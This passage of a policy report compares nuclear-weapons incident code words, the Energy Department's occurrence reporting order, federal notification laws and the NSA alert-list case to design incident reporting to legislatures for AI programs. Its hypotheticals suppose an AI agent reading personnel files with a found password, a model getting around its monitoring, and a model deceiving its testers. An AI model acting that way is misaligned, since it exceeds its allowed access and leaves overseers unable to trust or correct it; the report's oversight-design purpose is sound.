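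Both accounts could be true. Under the current manuals, an operational report does not replace a safety report, and the two are sent separately. If the same was true in 2007, a Bent Spear message could have reached the President without anyone entering a Bent Spear in the safety database the command used to print its list. This is only an inference, but it would explain why one of the best-known nuclear weapons errors in decades is missing from that list.

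The right code word also isn't obvious. The Air Force did not know where six warheads were for a day and a half, which sounds like an Empty Quiver, the code word for a lost weapon. But everyone believed the warheads were in the bunker, so nobody could report them lost, and nobody discovered the loss until a crew found them.

The public learned of the flight from a leak, when Michael Hoffman of Military Times broke the story in early September. Kristensen thinks the Air Force would otherwise probably have filed the event away. The Pentagon's rules did not encourage an announcement. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Accident and Incident Public Affairs (PA) Guidance* (1993), certified as current in 2003, required officials to confirm the presence of nuclear weapons after an accident in the United States if public safety or widespread alarm made it necessary. After a significant incident,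 the guidance only permitted them to confirm it, and only if the incident could escalate into an accident. So an event's category affected what officials would tell the public as well as whom they notified first.

It is less clear when anyone told Congress. No notification list required it. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2008) held the public hearing more than five months after the flight, and Senator Carl Levin opened it with the Air Force's investigators and the head of the Defense Science Board's task force.

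### What the reviews found

The Defense Science Board traced the flight to habits that had formed over years. Crews were supposed to spend about 45 minutes checking the storage building before any other work began, but they had started hooking up the trailer during the check. Harmless pylons had once stood behind orange cones with placards on several sides, but at Minot the marking had shrunk to a sheet of paper. The Air Force had stopped requiring signatures and serial number checks when bomber weapons changed hands, though it kept them for missile warheads that travel off base. Some crews did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload meant they had to look at it.

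Nobody above wing level had adequately reviewed these changes, and inspectors had missed them. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the study, told senators that the scope of inspections had become "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. The board also found that the Department had received credible warnings about its nuclear forces for at least a decade and had done little that lasted. An Air Force review made 36 recommendations and acknowledged that studies over the previous 15 years had identified many of the problems.

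In June 2008 the Secretary of the Air Force and General Moseley resigned over this and other incidents, according to The Black Vault, an archive of released government documents. A week later Gates appointed the Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, chaired by the former defense secretary James Schlesinger, which wrote the *Phase I Report* (2008). In October the Air Force announced a new command for its nuclear bombers and missiles.

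A lower-level report might have exposed the shortcuts at Minot before the flight. Under today's criteria, a violation of the weapon safety rules is a Dull Sword. But a crew that has come to see a shortcut as normal has no reason to report it.

### How categories shape the count

A legislature that asks how often something has gone wrong will get very different answers depending on the category of event it asks about. The Pentagon's published *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involved U.S. Nuclear Weapons* describes 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980. A 1970 study by Sandia, the laboratory that engineers much of each US nuclear weapon, found that at least 1,200 weapons had been in significant accidents and incidents between 1950 and March 1968, according to Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* (2013).

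These figures are compatible because the Pentagon counted events, while Sandia counted weapons and included lesser incidents. Palomares, for example, is one entry on the Pentagon's list but accounts for four weapons. Even if all 32 accidents had fallen within Sandia's shorter period, each would have had to involve about 38 weapons to reach 1,200, and the bombers at Palomares and Thule carried four each. Most of Sandia's weapons must therefore have been in events that the Pentagon did not class as accidents. Someone who asked only for accidents would have received a correct answer that left out nearly all the weapons Sandia counted.

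Record-keeping also affects the count. The list Kristensen obtained had 237 Dull Swords since 2001, while the Air Force's central safety database had 78 Dull Sword investigations at about the same time. Until 2005, the command deleted Dull Sword records once staff fixed the problem, or two years after the first report. A rise in the count after 2005 could mean more faults or just fewer deletions.

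The U.S. Air Force safety manual forbids using these reports for statistical comparisons between units, partly because careless comparisons can discourage accurate reporting. A committee overseeing AI programs should likewise be careful about treating a high count of incidents as a sign of failure, because if it does, program managers will find ways to report fewer.

### Adapting the scheme to AI

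What an AI program can most usefully copy is the habit of sorting by visible facts and leaving causes for later. The analyst at the depot could not tell what had caused the agent's log-on, but could say whether the agent was still running, whether it had touched a system outside the depot, and whether any files had left. A statute could build its categories on questions like these:

| Question for the person at the scene | If yes or unknown | When the legislature hears |
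|---|---|---|
| Is the system still acting outside its limits, with no confirmed way to stop it? | Highest category | By telephone, the same day |
| Have model weights left the program's control, or has the system acted on someone else's computers? | Second category | In writing, within days |
| Did the system break an approved limit, or show a dangerous ability that the baseline did not predict? | Third category | In writing, within weeks |
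| Did it depart from the baseline in some other way? | Lowest category | As a count with short descriptions, every quarter |

The deadlines are illustrative and would run from discovery. Treating "unknown" as "yes" is the important choice, because it keeps an office from gaining time by not investigating. This will produce some false alarms, but the program can lower an event's category later if someone outside the program agrees, as the Air Force requires.

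In the table, events at every severity level are also reported to the legislature. In the nuclear system, a Dull Sword event can stay within the service indefinitely. The safety manual bars staff from giving privileged safety reports to outside agencies without clearance from the Safety Center's lawyers. Full reports on every minor fault would overwhelm a committee, but a quarterly count with a line on each event would let its staff ask about any that seem misclassified. The law could also require the program to compare its urgent messages with its permanent incident list once a year. If the Air Force did send a Bent Spear message about Minot, that comparison would have shown that the event was missing from the list.

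The analogy with nuclear weapons fails because a model's behavior can't be counted the way warheads can. Each warhead has a serial number and can be in only one place, so a crew can discover a loss by looking at a rack. The Defense Science Board could therefore recommend serial number checks and signatures at every handover. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory won't show the theft. Signatures and inventories make sense for the parts of an AI program that can be counted, including authorized copies of the weights, running agents and each agent's permissions, but they won't reveal that a model has started to deceive its testers.

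The severity of an AI event is also harder to judge from one place. An officer who sees a dropped warhead learns little about whether the others are safe, but if one copy of a model finds a way around its monitoring, every other copy may be able to do the same, including copies in programs whose staff have never heard of the event. The person who discovers the event can't know how many offices use that model, so the first category will often be too low. A drafter should therefore require an AI program to raise the category and send a new notice whenever it learns that the behavior is more widespread than it first reported, rather than copy the Air Force's advice to raise a code word only when a response is urgent.

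## Reporting inside the program, as the Energy Department does

The US Department of Energy has a system for finding and fixing the causes of incidents at its national laboratories, weapons plants and cleanup sites, most of which contractors run. It is slower than the code word that gets news of a damaged nuclear weapon to headquarters within minutes, but the code word doesn't require anyone to find the cause or fix it. The Department's *Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2017), known as Order 232.2A, requires contractors to report "occurrences", which are events or conditions that harm or could harm people, property, the environment or the Department's mission. The reports go into a central database, the Occurrence Reporting and Processing System (ORPS).

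At least one laboratory's contract dropped the order in August 2026, but it is still a useful model for internal reports in an AI program because it sets a deadline for almost every step and the Department has published counts of the reports received.

### From discovery to closure

The first deadline runs from discovery, which the order defines as when facility staff become aware of an event, even if no one has yet decided that it is reportable. Staff may make the site safe before reporting, because reporting must not interfere with that work.

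The contractor must categorize the event within two hours of its discovery by comparing it with a list of 70 criteria. Each criterion has a report level of high, low or informational, which indicates severity. High-level events include serious injuries, violations of safety rules that could have caused harm, and conditions that need prompt action. Low-level events include lesser injuries, releases and damage. Informational events are concerns about safety or the mission, or events from which other sites might learn. If several criteria apply, the contractor records them all and uses the highest level.

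The contractor then notifies the Facility Representative, the person the Department assigns to monitor the site. The notice gives the category, location, time of discovery, effect on operations and immediate response, as far as the contractor knows them. A written report follows and must be clear enough for a general reader.

The facility manager next decides how deeply to investigate, based on how serious the event was or could have been. For a High event, the final report must give the corrective actions and the causes, and it must label the causes with standard codes from a guide that the Department of Energy reissued in 2024. The Facility Representative then either approves the report, which closes it, or rejects it and gives a reason.

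| Step | High | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorize | 2 hours after discovery | 2 hours after discovery | 2 hours after discovery |
| Notify the Facility Representative | 2 hours after categorization | 2 hours after categorization | Close of the next business day |
| Written report | Close of the second business day | 10 business days | 10 business days |
| Final report | 60 calendar days after categorization | Same as the written report | Same as the written report |
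| Approve or reject | 14 calendar days after the final report | Local procedures | Local procedures |
| Resubmit after a rejection | 21 calendar days | None set | None set |

These deadlines are flexible, because the order also accepts action "as soon thereafter as reasonably possible". It sets no deadline for completing the corrective actions. The Facility Representative checks whether the final report complies with the order, so a report can close before the parts for a repair have arrived. A legislature that receives such reports should ask when the program expects to finish each repair.

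### The ten groups of criteria

The criteria fall into ten groups. The counts in this table come from the Department of Energy's *ORPS Fiscal Years 2022-2025 In Review* (2026), which covers 4,027 reports. The counts total more than that because one event can meet criteria in several groups.

| Group | Example of a reportable event | Reports, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operational emergencies | A declared site emergency | 13 |
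| 2. Personnel safety and health | An electric shock | 1,446 |
| 3. Nuclear safety basis | A breach of a nuclear facility's technical safety limits | 390 |
| 4. Facility status | A safety system that would not have worked when needed | 885 |
| 5. Environmental | An oil spill of more than 100 gallons | 63 |
| 6. Contamination and radiation control | Radioactive material missing for more than a day | 165 |
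| 7. Nuclear explosive safety | A real nuclear explosive mistaken for a dummy | 24 |
| 8. Packaging and transportation | A highway accident involving a truck with hazardous cargo | 71 |
| 9. Noncompliance notifications | A written notice of violation from an outside regulator | 74 |
| 10. Management concerns and issues | A near-miss | 1,049 |

Only 369 of the reports, about 9 percent, were High. Another 2,309 were Low and 1,349 were Informational.

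### An electric shock, hour by hour

Suppose a technician replacing a power supply in a laboratory's computer room gets a mild shock from a cable that should have been dead. The technician is unhurt, but the event is still rated High because any unexpected contact with a live circuit is, whether or not it causes injury.

| Time | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, March 5, 2:10 p.m. | The technician gets the shock. Since the technician works in that room, this is also the time of discovery. | |
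| 2:40 p.m. | The technician tells a supervisor, who cuts the power and closes the room. | |
| 3:50 p.m. | The facility manager categorizes the event as High. | 4:10 p.m. |
| 5:20 p.m. | The manager telephones the Facility Representative. | 5:50 p.m. |
| Monday, March 9 | The laboratory files the written report. | 5:00 p.m. |
| Monday, May 4 | The laboratory files the final report, which traces the shock to a mislabeled breaker. | Same day |
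| Monday, May 18 | The Facility Representative rejects it because nobody checked the other breakers. | Same day |
| Monday, June 8 | The laboratory files a revised report. | Same day |

On the telephone, the manager cites criteria 2D(1), contact with hazardous energy, and 2D(2), discovery of an uncontrolled energy source, and gives the location, the time of discovery and the fact that one rack of computers is off. The manager doesn't have to know why the cable was live. The timetable depends on staff feeling safe enough to speak up promptly. If the technician had waited until the end of the shift to mention the shock, the two hours for categorizing would have run out before the manager heard of it.

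Slightly different facts would change the category. If someone had noticed the live cable during the job but nobody had touched it, the event would be Low. If the technician had found it with a meter in a routine check before the work began, the event would not be reportable at all. This exclusion keeps successful precautions out of the database, but it also means that a breaker panel with every label wrong would go unreported as long as the technicians kept checking.

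### Near-misses and management concerns

Group 10 has a separate criterion for near-misses. It covers events in which something physically happened and only luck prevented a reportable injury. For example, a server that slides off a lift and lands where a technician stood a minute earlier would count, but one stopped by a guardrail would not.

Sites reported 288 near-misses in four years, about half the 579 occupational injuries and exposures reported in the same period. One would expect close calls to outnumber injuries in most workplaces, so the database probably misses many of them. The number missing is hard to estimate because the criterion for a near-miss is narrow and every near-miss is classed as Informational. A program office may let sites keep Informational reports in their own systems, and the Department of Energy acknowledges that its count of Informational events is therefore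 probably too low.

Group 10 also contains a catch-all clause. An event that meets no other criterion is reportable if the facility manager or line management decides that it is significant for safety or a concern for any site. Sites used this discretionary clause 750 times in four years, in nearly one report out of five. Another criterion covers events likely to worry local officials, the press or the public, and sites used it only 11 times.

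Every event reported only under the catch-all is Informational, which is a serious defect. An unforeseen event may be the most dangerous one of the year, yet the Facility Representative need not hear of it until the next business day, and the report may never leave the site. The order partly compensates by requiring the head of the field office to promptly notify the Department's emergency operations center of events with broader implications. An AI statute could avoid the problem by allowing a catch-all event to have any severity category.

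### When small events add up

The catch-all also covers a "series of events" that meets none of the other criteria. Suppose technicians find four mislabeled breakers in a year, each during a routine check before work. None is reportable by itself, but a manager who looks at them together may decide that the labeling is unsafe and report the series. The order has no separate category for recurring problems. It sets no minimum number of events or time period for a series, so a manager who doesn't look at the events together doesn't have to report them.

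Headquarters staff can also look for patterns. Program offices review occurrence data for signs that something needs further study. The Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Operating Experience Program* (2026), a companion order approved in August 2026, requires the health and safety office to analyze occurrence reports for trends and issue notices at three levels:

- Level 1 covers the most significant events or trends. The Deputy Secretary approves it, and offices must respond formally and confirm what they have done.
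- Level 2 covers potentially significant safety issues and must include required or recommended actions.
- Level 3 alerts senior managers and requires no follow-up report.

Headquarters can find a pattern only in the reports it receives. If four laboratories each record a mislabeled breaker only in a local system, headquarters won't know that the problem has recurred. A statute for AI programs could set a numerical threshold, for example by making any three similar events within 90 days reportable, counted across every program that uses the same model. The reporting period would then start when staff discover the third event, so nobody would have to argue about when the pattern became obvious.

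Repeated reports of one fault cause the opposite problem. Reports about facility status rose from 227 in fiscal year 2022 to 302 in 2023, and the Department's review links the increase to a cluster at one site with faults in its fire protection system. By 2025 these equipment reports had fallen to 135, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in the Department's total from 1,104 reports to 917. A committee that saw only the totals would conclude that the Department had become much safer, but the number of High reports, which cover the worst events, was 97 in both 2023 and 2025.

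Order 232.2A lets a site combine repeated findings of old radioactive contamination from routine monitoring in a single report, for example each quarter, but the site must identify each finding and give its details. A similar rule would suit an AI agent that breaks the same limit every week, because the committee would get one document and could still see how many breaches there were.

### When the clock starts

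A deadline can run from the event itself, from its discovery or from its categorization. At the supply depot, suppose that the AI agent read the personnel files on March 2 and that the analyst noticed the log entries on March 11. The program manager then took until March 25 to decide that the event was reportable. A seven-day deadline for telling the legislature would fall on these dates:

| Clock starts at | Notice due | Days after the event |
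|---|---|---|
| The event | March 9 | 7 |
| Discovery | March 18 | 16 |
| Categorization, with no time limit for categorizing | April 1 | 30 |
| Categorization, with two hours allowed after discovery | March 18 | 16 |

The manager's two-week hesitation delays the notice by two weeks only if there is no time limit for categorizing the event. The Department of Energy counts its later deadlines from categorization but allows only two hours to categorize, so the first notice of a High or Low event is due within four hours of discovery.

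The choice of category can delay notice more than the choice of clock. If staff discover a High event at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the Facility Representative must hear of it by 8 p.m. If the manager calls it Informational, the deadline moves to 5 p.m. on Monday, 73 hours after discovery, and the written report is due in ten business days instead of two. A legislature could reduce the temptation to pick the lower category by setting one deadline for every first notice and letting the category affect only later steps.

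The order's definition of discovery doesn't fit software perfectly. A monitoring tool might have flagged the depot agent's log-on on March 2, in a message that nobody opened until March 11. Program staff could argue that they weren't aware of the event until then. A statute could settle this by starting the clock when a serious alert arrives, which would move the notice from March 18 to March 9. This rule would depend on a recorded time rather than on what a diligent office should have known. It would have to exclude low-level alerts, because a large computer system can produce thousands a day.

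### The separate order for nuclear energy facilities

In August 2025 the Department of Energy adopted a different order for facilities under its Office of Nuclear Energy, which promotes civilian reactors. *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025), or NE O 232.2, applies to those facilities in place of Order 232.2A. The Department made a minor change to the new order in October 2025, but the amended text does not identify the change.

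| | Order 232.2A | NE O 232.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 70, in ten groups | 27, in seven groups |
| Severity categories | High, Low and Informational | None |
| Near-misses, management concerns and series of events | Reportable | No criterion |
| First notice | 2 hours after categorization for High and Low | 4 hours after categorization |
| Written report | 2 or 10 business days | 2 business days |
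| Final report | 60 days for High | 90 days in one place, 60 in another |
| Review of the final report | Facility Representative must approve or reject High reports | Facility Representative "should" review |
| Publication | Final reports posted automatically | No posting rule |

The newer order drops the groups for management concerns, nuclear explosives, and notices from outside regulators. It also drops the separate criteria for unplanned explosions and lost radioactive material. The shift from early warning to reporting harm is clearest for criticality, an accident in which nuclear material starts a self-sustaining chain reaction. Order 232.2A requires a report when a facility is one failure away from such an accident, while NE O 232.2 requires one only when the accident occurs.

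The newer order is stricter in a few ways. It requires a written report within two business days for every event that remains reportable, and a final report that includes any causes found. Order 232.2A allows ten business days for a failed safety system and leaves the analysis to local procedures. The newer order also covers any fire inside a nuclear facility's primary containment, including one that goes out by itself within ten minutes, which the older order excludes from its High criterion. A program that wants a short list of serious events might reasonably prefer these terms, but the list has no catch-all category, so it doesn't cover new kinds of events.

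The order belongs to a series that replaced the Department's general rules for these facilities. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reported that officials had rewritten more than a dozen such orders to speed up experimental reactors and shared them with the companies before the public could read them. The new texts were about two-thirds shorter. The Department told NPR that cutting unnecessary rules would help innovation without jeopardizing safety. It later posted the orders on an Idaho National Laboratory website, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

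A change in reporting criteria can mislead a legislature that relies on an agency's internal reports. The Office of Nuclear Energy's sites filed 266 of the 4,027 reports between 2022 and 2025. If they file fewer after that, the reason could be only that fewer kinds of event are reportable. If an AI statute lets an agency write its own criteria, it should also require the agency to send the legislature any changes before they take effect.

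### Whether Order 232.2A is still in force

In February 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *DOE Standards of Interest to the DNFSB* (2026) still listed the 2019 amendment as the latest version of Order 232.2A. The Board is an independent agency that oversees safety at the Department's weapons sites. In August, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) announced a set of updated directives. ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) reported that about 58 had been revised or canceled.

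Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, lists Order 232.2A as removed from its contract on August 18, 2026, and its list of directives contains no obvious successor. An order on environment, safety and health reporting was removed the same day. The companion order on operating experience, approved on August 5, still requires headquarters staff to analyze occurrence reports, so the Department evidently expected to keep receiving them in some form. It may have merged the two reporting orders into something new, but these documents don't establish whether it canceled Order 232.2A or replaced it.

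Under the terms of Order 232.2A, a contractor whose contract includes the order remains bound by it after headquarters cancels it, until it is removed from the contract. Two laboratories could therefore be working under different rules at the same time. A drafter who wants to borrow from the order should copy its criteria and deadlines into the statute rather than cite it by number.

### What Congress sees

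Order 232.2A does not require anyone to notify Congress. Reports go from the contractor to the Facility Representative and then to the Department's headquarters. Someone in Congress can ask for them, or learn of a problem through an outside body such as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. For example, the Board told the Secretary of Energy in its *Annual Directives Letter* (2026) that recent changes to the Department's directives may affect nuclear safety. But an outside body can raise only the problems it knows about, and news of an accident can stay within a site for decades, as the 1988 disclosures about the Savannah River reactors showed.

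Order 232.2A gives the public more information than the nuclear weapons manuals do, because final reports in the database are automatically posted for public release. A committee aide could read them all, but the sites file about a thousand a year, or roughly four per working day, with no indication of which ones matter.

The public reports also leave out much of what a committee overseeing AI would most want to know. If an event involves classified information, the site files a version without it. The database excludes security events unless their consequences meet one of the criteria, and it must not even mention reports of counterintelligence concern. The theft of an AI model's weights by a foreign government would therefore not appear in the database.

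A legislature could get incident notices from this internal system with little extra work. The two-day written report on a High event is already in plain language and is completed before the investigation ends. A statute could require the agency to send a copy to the responsible committees on the day the report is filed, with a separate route for the classified and counterintelligence cases that the database excludes.

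### Unexpected model behavior at a national laboratory

The Department's laboratories are taking on more AI work. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives*, the Department's Genesis Mission brings together all 17 national laboratories to build a shared platform that links AI with supercomputers and scientific instruments. Order 232.2A predates this work and does not mention AI, but its criteria can be tried on invented events:

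| Event at a laboratory | Likely result under Order 232.2A |
|---|---|
| An AI controller sends liquid into the wrong tank and makes the process less safe | Low, as an operational event |
| A robot arm run by AI swings through the spot that a technician has just left | Informational, as a near-miss |
| A model asked to translate a document explains how to exploit a software flaw | Informational, if the manager judges it a concern |
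| An AI agent uses a password it found and reads personnel files | Probably excluded as a security event |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Excluded as a security event |

The order works well when an AI system causes a physical event, because its criteria apply regardless of the cause. Purely digital behavior is much harder to classify. For example, an agent that almost deletes a safety database would not meet the near-miss criterion, which requires that something physically happened.

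Two of the order's definitions support a broader reading. A "condition" includes anomalies in design or performance, and a "facility" can be any system, process or activity with a specific purpose, which could include a computing cluster or a model in training. But no one has to report a condition unless it meets one of the order's criteria, and the only one that fits the translation model is the catch-all. Berkeley Lab's procedure for applying the order describes the occurrences it aims to prevent as injuries, environmental damage, significant disruptions and breaches of regulations. A manager working from that description might not think of a model's strange answer as an occurrence.

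An event therefore falls under the catch-all only if a manager decides that it is significant, so a manager who dismisses the translation model's answer has not broken the order. The companion order on operating experience also requires sites to share lessons that are relevant elsewhere and could help prevent incidents. Unexpected behavior in a model that several laboratories use could qualify, but this duty has no deadline and produces a lesson for colleagues rather than an account of the event.

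Adding an eleventh group of criteria would be simpler than stretching the existing ones. The new group could use the same visible facts as the AI severity categories suggested earlier. But it would have to override the exclusion for security events, or the incident in which the agent read the personnel files would still go unreported.

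## Telling the legislature under existing laws on unplanned events

Five federal laws already require agencies to tell Congress when certain things go wrong. They cover safety events at civilian nuclear facilities, intelligence failures, security failures in defense programs, similar failures at Energy Department sites, and major breaches of government computer systems. They differ on nearly every point a drafter has to settle, the hardest being who decides whether an event must be reported.

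### Five laws side by side

| Law | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Recipient | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 U.S.C. 5848, abnormal occurrences | An unscheduled event at a licensed nuclear facility that is significant for public health or safety | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, subject to court review | Once a year | Congress | Basic facts to the public within 15 days, causes and remedies when known |
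| 50 U.S.C. 3092, intelligence failures | A "significant intelligence failure" | The heads of the intelligence agencies | None, but they must keep the committees "fully and currently informed" | The two intelligence committees | More information if a committee asks |
| 10 U.S.C. 2723, defense security failures | A security or counterintelligence failure, or a compromise of classified information, that is likely to cause significant harm | The Secretary of Defense | 30 days after the Department determines that it happened | The two Armed Services Committees | None |
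| 10 U.S.C. 6225 (formerly 50 U.S.C. 2656), atomic energy defense security failures | The same kinds of failure at an Energy Department or contractor-run facility | The Secretary of Energy | 30 days after the Department determines that it happened | The two Armed Services Committees | None |
| 44 U.S.C. 3554, information security | A "major incident" | The agency, using a definition from the White House budget office | 7 days after there is a "reasonable basis to conclude" that it happened | Five named committees, plus the relevant authorizing and appropriations committees | Updates, a summary and an annual report |

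Under the U.S. Code's *Abnormal occurrence reports* section, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, decides which events are significant and lists them in one report to Congress after the fiscal year ends. An event in October 2025 would therefore not appear in a report until at least October 2026. However, the Commission must also publicize the date, place, nature and probable consequences of each event within 15 days of receiving information about it. Members of Congress can learn of the event from that public notice, but a secret AI program has no such notice to make up for a slow report.

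The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* requires both milestone and incident notices. Agency heads must tell the intelligence committees about "any significant anticipated intelligence activity" and any significant failure. The law doesn't define a failure. Since 2001 it has required these reports to be in writing, with a concise statement of the facts and an explanation of their significance. An AI statute should also require that explanation, because a committee aide may not see why it matters that a model opened the wrong database.

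The U.S. Code's *Notice to congressional committees of certain security and counterintelligence failures* requires the Secretary of Defense to report a security failure only if the Secretary considers it likely to cause significant harm to national security. A note in the same chapter gives the Secretary 72 hours to report a confirmed theft of certain conventional weapons, including handguns and hand grenades. The Armed Services Committees could therefore learn about a stolen handgun weeks before they learn that a classified AI model's weights were stolen.

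A September 2026 copy of the U.S. Code's *Notice to Congressional Committees of Certain Security and Counterintelligence Failures* shows that Congress repealed the Energy Department's equivalent, section 2656 of title 50, in December 2025 and put a similar section in title 10. The requirement could cover the theft of a model's weights from a national laboratory, which the Department's occurrence database excludes because it is a security event.

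Both security laws also state that they give nobody authority to withhold information on the ground that telling the Armed Services Committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. The intelligence law, by contrast, gives an agency some room to hold things back, because it requires reports only "to the extent consistent with due regard for" protecting secret sources and methods.

The information security law, in the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities*, has the shortest deadline of the five laws and requires the most detailed follow-up. Congress left the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, to define "major incident" for agencies, and required the office to brief Congress while writing the definition.

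### The NSA alert list

In January 2009 the Justice Department told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, that a National Security Agency (NSA) system did not work as the agency had described it. The fullest account is the department's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), which includes a declaration by the NSA's director, Lieutenant General Keith Alexander.

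Since May 2006 NSA had been collecting telephone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had been in contact and when, but not what anyone said. The court allowed NSA to search them only by using a number for which the agency had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to specified terrorist targets.

NSA also kept an alert list of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. When new records arrived, software compared them with the list and alerted an analyst to any match. If the number on the list had already met the court's standard, the software could then search the archive for its contacts, and for the contacts of those contacts. Otherwise, an analyst could review the number, but could use it to search the archive only if it met the standard.

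NSA had told the court that every number on the list met the standard. On January 15, 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 telephone numbers and other identifiers on the list, or about 11 percent, had met it. NSA was comparing the other 15,900 with incoming call records without the review it had described to the court.

The mistake began with the phrase "archived data" in the court's order, which restricted access to that data. At NSA, the phrase normally meant data already stored for analysts to use, so the staff who designed the alert list concluded that the order did not restrict what they did with incoming records. An NSA lawyer approved their procedures on May 25, 2006, the day after the first order, and added a reminder that analysts had to meet the standard before they searched the archive.

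That August, another NSA lawyer drafted the agency's first report to the court and wrote that numbers failing the standard did not go on the list. The lawyer circulated the draft and asked colleagues to make sure all of it was "absolutely true". The main reviewer from the operational side saw that the draft left out the unapproved part of the list, but thought it was legally correct because nobody could search the archive from an unapproved number. NSA repeated the description in its later reports, up to December 2008.

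The reports also gave the wrong size for the list. In December 2008 NSA told the court that the list held 27,090 identifiers, but that figure came from a separate table of numbers that had passed review. The real list was about a third smaller, so counting it would have revealed an error in the report.

The court later asked who had known that the list contained unapproved numbers. In his answer, Alexander named at least nine people who knew, or may have known, since May 2006. Five of them, including two lawyers, were on the distribution list for the reports to the court. NSA's inspector general had assessed the program's controls in September 2006, but the agency's internal oversight focused on searches of the archive. Alexander also wrote that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

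The error came to light when lawyers from outside the agency asked how the list worked.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 9, 2009 | Justice Department lawyers discuss the alert list at a briefing at NSA. They email the agency the same day to check that they have understood it. |
| January 14 | NSA confirms most of what they understood. |
| January 15 | The Justice Department notifies the court. |
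| January 24 | NSA shuts the alert process down after its attempt at a repair loads the wrong list. |
| January 30 | The Director of National Intelligence learns of the problem. |
| February 17 | The government concedes that its descriptions were inaccurate and that the court had not authorized this use of the list. |
| February 25 | NSA notifies the House intelligence committee in writing. |

The last date comes from *NSA Memo* (2009), an index entry by the American Civil Liberties Union that evidently swaps the memo's date and its release date. If February 25 is right, the committee was told 41 days after the court. The news agency AP reported in April 2009 that the Justice Department had told the intelligence and judiciary committees of both chambers in late February about a problem with NSA surveillance. The timing fits, but AP's source was an unnamed congressional official, and the story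 may concern a different or wider problem because it described improper access to calls and emails.

The public did not learn the details until September 2013, when the government released court documents and the Los Angeles Times reported on them in *NSA admits wrongly adding 16,000 phone numbers to ‘alert list’* (2013).

NSA argued that the practical damage was limited. It reviewed the 275 reports it had issued from the archive since 2006, 31 of which had started with an automated alert, and found that none was based on a search from an unapproved number. But Alexander accepted that the inaccurate description had kept the court from judging for itself whether NSA was following the court's orders. In March 2009 Judge Reggie Walton found that NSA had compared the records every day with thousands of numbers that had not met the standard, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse,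 a University of Michigan database of court cases.

### Where the time went

NSA began using the alert list in this way soon after May 25, 2006, and the House committee learned of it about two years and nine months later. Roughly 95 percent of that time had passed before the Justice Department's lawyers visited on January 9, 2009. A strict deadline for telling Congress would have sped this up by a few weeks at most, because for most of the period nobody thought there was anything to report.

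A drafter could address this by requiring programs to report when a system works differently from how they described it to their overseers. Such a clause would cover the alert list even if the technical staff were right about the court's order, because NSA's description was wrong under any reading of the order. It would also cover an AI program that tells a committee its agent can open one database and later finds that the agent can open three, even if the agent has never used the other two.

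The clause works only if people who know the system read the description. A law could require the engineers who built the system to confirm in writing that each description sent to the legislature is accurate, including its numbers. Even that might have failed at NSA, where a knowledgeable reviewer read the draft and approved it. Someone from outside the program should therefore question the engineers regularly. After the error, the government promised the court that Justice Department and NSA staff would hold a compliance meeting at least once before each renewal of the program, and that lawyers from both agencies would approve automated queries before NSA used them.

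### When nobody makes the determination

The 30-day deadlines for reporting defense and atomic energy security failures start only when the department determines that a failure took place, and neither law limits how long that determination may take. The deadlines also depend on the Secretary judging that significant harm is likely, and neither law sets a time limit for that judgment.

Suppose a contractor finds an intruder on June 3 on a server that holds a classified model's weights. The logs show that a large file left the network, but the intruder deleted the entry that would identify it. Investigators conclude on November 20 that the file was the weights. The Armed Services Committees could then be notified as late as December 20, more than six months after the contractor found the intruder, without anyone missing a deadline. Under the information security law, the seven-day period would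 probably have started in June, because an intruder and a large outgoing file are a reasonable basis to conclude that something serious happened.

The alert list is an example of this. There is no sign that officials put off a decision to delay telling Congress, and no 30-day deadline applied to them. But if a deadline like the Defense Department's had applied, the 30 days would not have started in 2006, 2007 or 2008, because the staff who knew what was on the list saw no failure and so would not have determined that one had occurred.

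Even in 2009, officials could have defended more than one starting date. The notice to Congress would have been due on February 14 if they counted from January 15, when the Justice Department notified the court, and on March 19 if they counted from February 17, when the government conceded that the court had not authorized the practice. A notice sent on February 25 would have been 11 days late by the first count and about three weeks early by the second.

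The 2007 flight from Minot may be another example. If the Air Force never formally designated the event, a deadline counted from the designation would never have arrived.

Congress still sets deadlines of this kind. The U.S. Code's *Congressional Notification of Intelligence Collection Adjustments* requires the NSA's director to report certain large changes in what the agency collects within 30 days of determining that they occurred.

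Other laws avoid the problem by counting the deadline from an event that officials can't postpone so easily. The U.S. Code's *Notification regarding air release of radioactive or hazardous material* gives the Secretary of Energy two business days to tell the defense committees if harmful material escapes into the air from waste at Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington State. The two days start when someone notifies the Secretary or a designee, so a slow decision in the Secretary's office would not delay the notice, though a slow report from the site still would. The version of the U.S. Code in force before the December 2025 changes allowed 15 days to report an accidental nuclear chain reaction that injured someone or shut down a facility, counted from the accident itself. Counting from the accident works because nobody overlooks a shutdown, but it would suit few AI events.

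The public notice deadline in the abnormal occurrence law starts too early. The Commission has 15 days from receiving information about an event to tell the public, but the event is not an abnormal occurrence until the Commission determines that it is significant. If the determination takes three months, the deadline passes before anyone knows that it applies.

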